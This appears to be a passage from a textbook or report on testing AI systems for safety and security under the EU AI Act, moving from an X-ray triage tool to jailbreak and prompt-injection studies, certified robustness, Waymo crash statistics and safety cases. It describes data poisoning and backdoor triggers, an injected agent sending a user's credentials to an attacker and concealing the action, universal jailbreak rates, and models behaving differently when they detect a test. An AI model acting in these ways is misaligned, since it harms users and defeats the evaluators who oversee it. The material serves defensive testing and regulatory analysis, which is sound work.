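| Misses per 1,000 collapsed lungs | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Serious harms a year, at 1 in 25 misses | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The loss is seven points, so the tool fails its specification. That drop more than doubles the number of misses.

Until the maker fixes the problem, the hospital can have staff sort the images by eye again. Their detection rate of 92% is also below the specified 93%, but their misses would cause about 1.87 serious harms a year, compared with 4.8 for the tool.

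The maker then has to find the cause. If the hospital opened a larger intensive care unit in the same month, some of the loss may come from the change in patients rather than the scanners, so the maker should compare bedside images only with other bedside images, and do the same for the remaining images. It should also check whether the tool still ranks the images well. If it does but gives them all lower scores, a lower threshold may be enough.

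Suppose a lower threshold increases the number of flagged images from 5,000 to 5,800 a year and detection to 94%. The tool would miss 60 collapsed lungs and cause 2.4 serious harms, which meets the specification and is within the absolute limit of 2.5 harms. The maker should confirm this on images it did not use to choose the threshold. It should also restrict the new threshold to the new scanners, because hospitals with the old ones do not have the problem it fixes, and it would lengthen their priority queues.

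## Testing against deliberate attack

Unlike a new scanner, an attacker searches for the images the X-ray tool handles worst, and tries another attack when the maker fixes a weakness. Average performance is a poor measure of security, so testers measure how much effort it takes to make a system fail.

### The attacks that Article 15(5) lists

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control four kinds of attack, as well as model flaws.

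*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as authoritative. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they happen. For systems that classify or predict, its main categories are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

| Article 15(5) | Example for the X-ray tool | NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone relabels collapsed lungs as healthy in the images for the next retraining | Poisoning |
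| Model poisoning | The maker builds on a free pre-trained network in which someone has hidden a trigger | Poisoning |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Someone alters an image so that the tool overlooks a collapsed lung | Evasion |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone copies the model, or works out whose X-rays its maker trained it on | Privacy |
| Model flaws | The model ignores the edges of an image, and an attacker takes advantage of this | None, because NIST classifies attacks, and a flaw is something an attack exploits |

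The duty covers attempts to alter the tool's use, outputs or performance, but the list that follows it also includes confidentiality attacks. A thief who copies the model, for example, does not alter any of these.

"Model flaws" is the vaguest item on the list. Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the term has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the other attacks on the list can work against a model that is functioning normally. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI.

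One proposed test for whether a weakness is specific to AI is to imagine that the provider replaced the model with fixed rules written by people. If the weakness would disappear, it is specific to AI. An altered X-ray that the network misclassifies exploits this kind of weakness, but a stolen password does not, because the thief could reorder the queue whatever software produced it.

Data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. About 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden trigger, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and X-ray models may behave differently. Still, a maker that trains on images from many hospitals should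 not assume that a few bad files among millions will be harmless.

### Why the list suits agents poorly

For generative AI, NIST adds categories of attack including *indirect prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in material the system will read, such as an email or a web page. Article 15(5) does not name this attack, though it arguably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake. Even if it does not, the general duty to be resilient would still apply, because the article's list is not exhaustive.

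A deeper problem, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the list concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, but an attacker can exploit an agent through a series of actions that each look harmless. In one of their examples, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them to the attacker. Reading web pages, opening files and sending data are all normal actions for a coding agent.

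The harm may also appear only over time. A hijacked agent could, for example, give mostly sensible advice about money or health while gradually steering the user's choices. A tester who judged each answer separately might find nothing wrong.

Sometimes the attacker is the person running the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that used agents built on Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage. A duty to resist "unauthorised third parties" fits this case badly, unless the provider's terms make such a user unauthorised.

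The Act also requires little of deployers, who often decide which tools and permissions an agent gets. A company that lets its agent issue refunds without approval makes a successful attack much more damaging, even if the agent's provider has fully complied with Article 15.

### What a test has to specify

A provider's statement that its system withstood an attack means little without the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, set these out for a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the AI Security Institute:

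- **Knowledge:** Participants saw the whole conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause.
- **Access:** They controlled one part of one outside source, such as an email or a file.
- **Budget:** They could make as many attempts as they liked during the competition, but each attack had to work in a single turn.
- **Success:** In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also conceal it from the user in its final answer.

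Real attackers usually know less about the conversation, but they may be able to send a second email after seeing the first one fail, which the rules did not allow. The competition therefore measured an upper bound on success only for single-turn attacks.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

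1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker who can make 200 attempts in an afternoon would therefore probably break a system advertised as blocking 99% of attacks.

Real attempts to attack a system are seldom independent. Two hundred copies of a failed attack may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed in far fewer than 200 attempts. Testers should therefore be free to adapt their attacks to the defence, and should report the share of attackers who had succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating it from a single per-attempt success rate.

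Suppose testers alter X-rays that arrive from outside clinics, and 3 of 300 attempts hide a collapsed lung from the tool. The maker could have the software send a clinic's images to a doctor after five suspicious files. With the same model, an attacker limited to five attempts has about a 5% chance of success, compared with 87% for 200 attempts. But someone who controls the accounts of 40 clinics has 200 attempts again, so testers should include accounts, as well as time and money, in the resources they assume an attacker has.

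A test result also goes out of date when the provider changes the system. *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. Running the old attacks on the new model before release would have revealed the problem.

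### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

The AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. For certain kinds of request, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

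A single model can be much better protected against some harmful requests than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team, the group that simulates attacks, said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributed improvements in protection to developers' effort and investment, not to the models' greater capability. A provider therefore cannot expect its next model to be more secure just because it is more capable.

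The red team later needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The number of hours experts need may also be a temporary measure of difficulty, since in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

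*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of an attack in dollars. In July 2026, the FAR.AI team tested four leading models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They combined known attack techniques in 1,000 random ways and 500 expert-guided ways. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

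| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zeros show that better protection was possible, but do not prove the last two models were secure. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a random test of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so that rate would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to a particular model, which are often the most powerful.

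They also found that a new version can be safer in one area without being safer overall. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

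Successful attacks grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of ones that worked. More capable models were only slightly more secure, if at all. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, which suggests that a provider cannot rely on attackers needing a new strategy for each product. The results are less useful for ranking the models exactly, because participants chose which ones to attack and a few skilled people had a large influence. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they might do better or worse in normal use.

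Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeating it with new scenarios makes it harder for developers to prepare for a fixed set of questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also includes models from November 2026. In its test of safeguards against requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 independent attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 against Gemini 4 Neon.

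### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically to defeat them. Talluri reviews a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models defended against altered images. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than first reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

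One reason was that the original evaluators had not tuned their attacks to the defence. Another was *gradient masking*. Many attacks use the model's calculations to find the small change to an image that would most increase its error. Some defences disrupt those calculations without removing the weakness, so the standard attack fails but a different one succeeds.

Language models have the same problem. Talluri cites a study in which a better attack raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 re-test of 12 defences, in which adaptive attacks got past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. The attacks broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

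A defence can also protect against one attack but leave the model open to another. In a study of 16 image models, researchers tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. A real attacker can choose the most damaging attack, so the worst result matters more than the average.

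These studies probably overstate the danger to a typical product. The researchers often had full access to the model and unlimited attempts, whereas a company can monitor its users and ban suspicious accounts. But a defence that depends on secrecy stops working if someone steals the model or the company releases it for anyone to download.

### What a certified guarantee proves

A *certified* defence is an attempt to escape this cycle. Instead of testing particular attacks, engineers prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's decision. For a model *f*, an image *x* and any change δ, the guarantee is

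f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ R

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and R is the certified limit. A common way to obtain such a guarantee is *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If there are two possible answers, the limit is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

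Here σ is the strength of the noise, and *p* is a cautious estimate of how often the winning answer occurs. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts *p* into a distance. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose each pixel of an X-ray has a value from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the noise is 0.25 and the winning answer occurs 99% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, an attacker who changed every pixel equally could change each by only 0.0026 before leaving the certified range, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 shades of grey. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, which is larger than R and so outside the guarantee.

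Within that range, the guarantee holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, and no ordinary test can show that. But an attacker may go beyond the range. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 is a change of about 11, far beyond the limit. The maker could extend the range by adding more noise, but the noise might hide the thin line that shows where a lung has collapsed.

The guarantee also covers only whether the decision stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the tool misses a collapsed lung in 99% of the noisy copies, the maker can certify that small changes to the image will not alter that wrong answer. The certificate applies to one image at a time and gives no protection against poisoned training data or theft of the model. For text, even defining a small change is hard, because a single word can reverse the meaning.

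Finally, the software that checks such proofs can contain mistakes. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established tools for verifying neural networks. A buyer should ask which changes a certificate covers, how large they can be, and what share of realistic images the guarantee holds for.

### What level of security is "appropriate"

Nolte and colleagues argue that "resilient" in the AI Act does not mean unbreakable, because Article 9 accepts some residual risk and nobody can anticipate every attack. If it did, probably no current AI system could comply. They also point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. The reason may be that providers have more control over their own mistakes than over other people's attacks.

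One way to decide what is appropriate is to compare a system with the state of the art. Timm and colleagues propose a "Minimal Standard", under which models should resist readily available jailbreaks by using defences that other developers have publicly described and already use. The European Union's ban on sexual deepfakes uses a similar comparison and also requires providers to consider foreseeable circumvention. A provider that fails such a test cannot easily argue that better protection is infeasible, because its competitors have already achieved it.

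Passing the test proves much less because, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected, the state of the art may just be whatever the industry currently does. A provider can also fall below the standard without changing anything if its competitors improve. Nolte and colleagues accept this for robustness, arguing that providers must regularly update what counts as an appropriate level.

Testers can also measure security by how much an attack costs. Security may be sufficient if an attack costs more than the attacker could gain. For example, few thieves would spend $10,000 to hijack a shopping agent that can refund at most $50. This measure works less well for terrorists, who aren't seeking profit. It also works poorly for jailbreaks that people share, because the first attacker might pay $278 but everyone who copies the method pays almost nothing. Attackers can also switch to the least secure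 model, so an expensive defence on one model may do little to reduce the total danger while a rival model costs $58 to break.

The remaining approach is to consider what a successful attack would allow someone to do. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Developers could wait to fix a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but would need to respond immediately to one that gives reliable help with a biological weapon. The weakness is that developers would often be grading their own products' failures.

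Article 15(5) is closest to this last approach, because it requires solutions appropriate to "the relevant circumstances and the risks". But a provider can combine all the approaches. The possible consequences of an attack determine how much resistance a system needs, the resources an attacker needs are one measure of the resistance it has, and the state of the art sets a minimum.

Altering one image could cause the X-ray tool to seriously harm one patient. If someone instead poisoned an update that goes to 200 similar hospitals, and the tool missed every collapsed lung for a month, about 16,700 patients would be affected. At the usual rate of 1 serious harm per 25 misses, about 670 of them would be seriously harmed, compared with about 33 in a normal month. The maker should therefore spend more on protecting its updates than on detecting altered images, even if an image is easier to alter.

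The maker can also limit the damage from an attack it fails to prevent. It could send each update to two hospitals first and let staff restore the previous version immediately. For an agent, it might cap each payment or require a person to approve it. These limits still work even if the attacker has complete control of the model, provided the model cannot change them.

Whichever approach a provider chooses, it has to explain its choice. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) found 23 duties in the Act related to safety, security or robustness, 15 of them for providers of high-risk systems. Many of these duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". The researchers suggest that providers record why each defence suits the context, along with the evidence and any counterarguments, and update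 the record as new attacks appear. Their proposal was still a work in progress, and engineers had to write the arguments by hand.

### Standards and the presumption of compliance

A provider has less to prove if it can rely on a *presumption of compliance*, which means that authorities treat the system as meeting a requirement unless there is evidence that it does not. Several European laws and standards deal with AI security, but not all of them create this presumption.

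| Instrument | Status | Effect on Article 15(5) | Use for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties apply from 11 December 2027 | Can count as compliance | None, because it excludes medical devices |
| Certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act | Voluntary | Presumption for the requirements it covers | Possible, if a suitable scheme exists |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published standard | No automatic presumption | Evidence of good practice |
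| prEN 18282 | Draft | Presumption once the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal | Possible once cited |

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most products with digital elements, from smart locks to office software. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets these requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, provided the manufacturer shows in its declaration of conformity that the system achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer therefore has to address poisoned data as well as set good password rules and update software promptly.

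Nolte and colleagues point out a mismatch between the AI Act and certification under the older Cybersecurity Act. The Cybersecurity Act's definition of a cyber threat includes accidents, whereas the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. A certificate could therefore cover accidents, which Article 15(5) does not, and still leave out attacks specific to AI.

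The European standards body ETSI based its AI security standard, EN 304 223, on a voluntary British code of practice. The standard has 13 principles that cover a system from design to the end of its life. Providers can use it to show that they followed recognised good practice, but complying with it does not prove compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

The standard written specifically for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. Two other European standards bodies published the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, for consultation in May 2026 and plan to publish the final version in January 2027. That would be about eleven months before the first high-risk requirements apply, if the date does not slip.

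The draft is organised around the five items in Article 15(5), with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act does not, but its section on threats to generative AI is only about a page long.

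Several of its requirements match the features of a sound test. The provider must consider what the attacker knows, test at particular points in the system's life, and run red-team exercises that combine different attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, but it could let a provider avoid an expensive measure.

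CEN-CENELEC also leave conventional security, such as passwords and network protection, to other standards. The maker of the X-ray tool would need both conventional and AI-specific protection, because an intruder will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. The draft is intended to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But its section on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, so providers will probably still have to decide for themselves how many attempts a system should withstand.

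## How much evidence is enough, and who checks it

A test supports a safety claim only if it includes enough cases. Basar and colleagues tested a commercial X-ray product that found 19 of 21 collapsed lungs, but 21 cases are too few to tell whether the product is excellent or poor. The rarer a failure is, the more cases a maker needs, and for the worst failures it may never have enough before release. The maker then has to combine several kinds of evidence in an argument, and someone has to check that argument.

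### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the X-ray tool's maker wants to show that the tool misses fewer than 5% of collapsed lungs. It collects *n* X-rays that show the condition, and the tool flags every one. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker needs enough cases that a tool with a 5% miss rate would rarely get through them all:

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95, which is 58.4, so the maker needs 59 cases. If the tool flags all 59, the maker can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. This means a tool with a miss rate of 5% or more would pass this test at most 1 time in 20. For small miss rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

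Only X-rays that show a collapsed lung count towards the 59. At 1 case per 100 scans, the maker needs about 5,900 scans, or three weeks of the hospital's work. It could find 59 cases faster in an archive, but an archive lists only the collapsed lungs that someone noticed, so the faintest ones may be missing.

A perfect score is a harsh requirement, because even a very good tool misses a case occasionally. The maker can permit some misses if it tests more cases:

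| Misses permitted | Collapsed lungs needed | Scans needed | Chance that a tool with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 87% |

The maker has to choose a row before testing. If it plans for 59 cases, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 93 cases, it gives the tool two chances to pass. A tool with a 5% miss rate would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

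The tool in this example misses exactly 5% of collapsed lungs, so it would almost certainly fail all of these tests. Its specification is looser and permits a miss rate of up to 7%. But because 5% and 7% are close together, the maker would need about 900 cases of collapsed lung to have a four in five chance of showing that the tool meets the specification. Collecting that many cases would take about 90,000 scans, or most of a year.

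A good overall result may also be weak evidence about a small group. Only about 6 of the 59 patients would have had a bedside X-ray. Six cases without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%, so the maker has to collect enough bedside cases separately.

Serious harm is much rarer than a miss. To show directly that the tool causes fewer than 2.5 serious harms per 100,000 scans, the maker would need about 120,000 scans in a row without one. A tool with a true rate of 2 per 100,000 would have only a 9% chance of achieving this. A more practical method is to measure the miss rate and multiply it by an estimate of how often a miss leads to harm, but the conclusion then depends on that estimate too.

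### How many miles a car needs

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

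"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US average for human drivers. Waymo had driven almost that far, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver by June 2026. But its record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for robotaxis, because it includes motorways and country roads.

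Waymo's own comparison uses outcomes that are common enough to count:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |

The benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that American companies must send to the federal road safety agency. It also publishes the identification numbers of those reports so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

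Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with methods suited to rare events. Its figures imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The interval around 3 crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of about 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exactly right. For crashes with any injury, the interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%.

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that drivers fail to report 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

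Differences in the human benchmark also explain most of the variation between cities. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could still be 60% higher than the human rate. The same result in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, because the human benchmark predicts about ten serious crashes over Waymo's 67 million miles there.

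### Checks on Waymo's figures

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo lists the institute among its research partners, but insurers have their own reason to want accurate figures because they pay for the crashes.

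Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as the exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The result for a single city probably depends heavily on which crashes and which human drivers an analyst includes.

Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The second comparison partly answers Koopman and Widen's concern about a "risk subsidy", because it suggests that newer equipment explains little of the difference.

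*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the share of crashes of each type, without using mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that intersection collisions and single-vehicle crashes have fallen the most. The method cannot show whether robotaxis crash less often overall, but errors in estimating how far people drive do not affect it.

Critics have also questioned how far the results apply. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare, as Quartz (2026) noted. The results therefore provide little evidence about safety on country roads or the risk of a rare failure that kills many people.

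*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Unlike a human-driven car, an empty Waymo has nobody inside to injure, which could exaggerate the reduction in injuries. This is unlikely to explain most of the reduction, because the number of crashes in which an airbag opened depends less on how many people were in the car, and it fell by the same 82%.

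Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of city streets. But Waymo could collect most of this evidence only after putting the cars on the road.

### Testing by scenario

Developers can gather evidence faster by simulating dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Myers and Saigol describe a database of scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words, such as another car cutting in. A *logical* scenario gives ranges of values, such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value, so the simulator can run it.

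One proposal scores the results with two kinds of rule. Under the absolute rules, the automated car fails the whole assessment if it causes a collision while every other road user behaves reasonably. Statistical rules apply when someone else behaves unreasonably, because even a good driver cannot avoid every crash that others cause. The software then scores how severe each outcome is, and the tester combines the scores from many runs, since neither a single successful run nor a single unavoidable crash shows how safe the car is.

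In the earlier example, another car cut in once every 10 hours, and the limit was 1 serious injury per 10 million hours. Fewer than 1 in a million cut-ins may therefore end in a serious injury. By the zero-failure rule, the developer needs about 3 million simulated cut-ins without a serious injury. Encountering that many on the road would take about 30 million hours.

The saving depends on the simulated cars braking, skidding and colliding like real ones, and on the developer knowing how often cut-ins happen. If cut-ins happen twice as often as the developer thought, the risk from them is twice the estimate, even if every simulation was correct. A tester who runs mostly difficult cut-ins has to weight the results by how common each kind is, or the car will look worse than it is.

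### What tests before release can miss

No list of scenarios includes situations that nobody thought of, but testers can estimate how often such situations will occur, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. Suppose testers record unusual features in 5,900 X-rays, such as a pacemaker or a necklace, and 12 of these features appear exactly once. The chance that the next scan shows a feature they have never seen is then roughly 12 in 5,900. At the hospital, that would be about 200 scans a year on which the tool's performance is unknown.

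A software update can also make earlier evidence outdated. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are spread across many versions of its software. The X-ray tool's maker could repeat the 59-case test for four updates a year using less than a quarter of the hospital's scans. A carmaker can't drive 275 million miles before each update, so it has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for the earlier miles to count.

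Test results also lose value if the test data leak into training. Suppose 30 of the 59 X-rays were in a public collection that the maker used to train the model. The model may have memorized them, so only the other 29 count as evidence. If the model misses none of those 29, the test supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%, rather than 5%.

Even without a leak, a test becomes less reliable if a developer uses it too often. If a developer tries 20 versions that each miss 5% of cases, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes the 59-case test by luck. The developer should therefore keep a final set of images that its engineers never see.

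Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, because the most capable models may then behave differently. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition, it misbehaved more often in some tests.

Carmakers have deliberately exploited this weakness. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Repeating the standard emissions test would not have exposed it. Developers of AI models can similarly test with realistic tasks and compare the results with the models'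 behaviour in actual use.

### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains how its parts fit together for automated vehicles. The main claim is that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. The case must also state its context, because a claim that is true on city streets may be false on a motorway.

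Loba and colleagues distinguish a *risk argument*, which explains how the safeguards control each hazard, from a *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to believe the risk argument, for instance that the test images resemble the hospital's real ones. They also recommend looking for *defeaters*, facts that would make a claim fail. They found that carmakers' published safety reports often don't state their line of argument, so readers have to work out how the evidence supports the conclusion.

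Developers of advanced AI models have started using safety cases too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced them and that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A short safety case for the X-ray tool might start with this claim: at this hospital, the tool's misses will cause no more than 2.5 serious harms a year. It could rest on four smaller claims, all with invented evidence:

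| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 6% of collapsed lungs | 100 misses in 2,000 archived cases, so below 5.9% with 95% confidence | The archive leaves out cases that nobody ever found |
| At most 1 in 25 misses ends in serious harm | 4 serious harms among 100 missed cases that the hospital followed up | There are few cases, and doctors' habits may have changed |
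| The tool sorts only scans within its intended purpose | Logs of the software's checks on age and scanner | Some labels are missing or wrong |
| Updates do not make the tool worse | A test on unseen images before each release | Engineers have seen the images |

The argument that connects them is mostly arithmetic. Each year 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. The tool misses at most 60 of them, and 1 in 25 of the missed patients comes to serious harm. That makes at most 2.4 serious harms a year, which is just within the limit.

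The second claim is the weakest, because it rests on only four harmed patients. With 95% confidence, 4 harms in 100 misses show only that the true share of misses causing serious harm is below about 9%. At 9%, even 50 misses a year would cause 4.5 serious harms. The evidence may also date from before the hospital bought the tool, when doctors read every scan carefully. If doctors now skim the unflagged scans, missed patients wait longer and a larger share of them are seriously harmed.

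Collecting more data would be slow. With 50 misses a year, the share must stay below 5% to meet the limit. If the true share is 4%, the maker would need to follow up about 2,700 missed cases to have a good chance of showing that it is below 5%. That would take this hospital 55 years, though 200 similar hospitals could do it in about three months.

Changing the system would help more. Suppose a strict deadline for reading every scan halves the share to 2%. The maker would then need only about 250 missed cases, because the true figure would be much further from the limit. A larger safety margin therefore protects patients and makes the safety case easier to prove.

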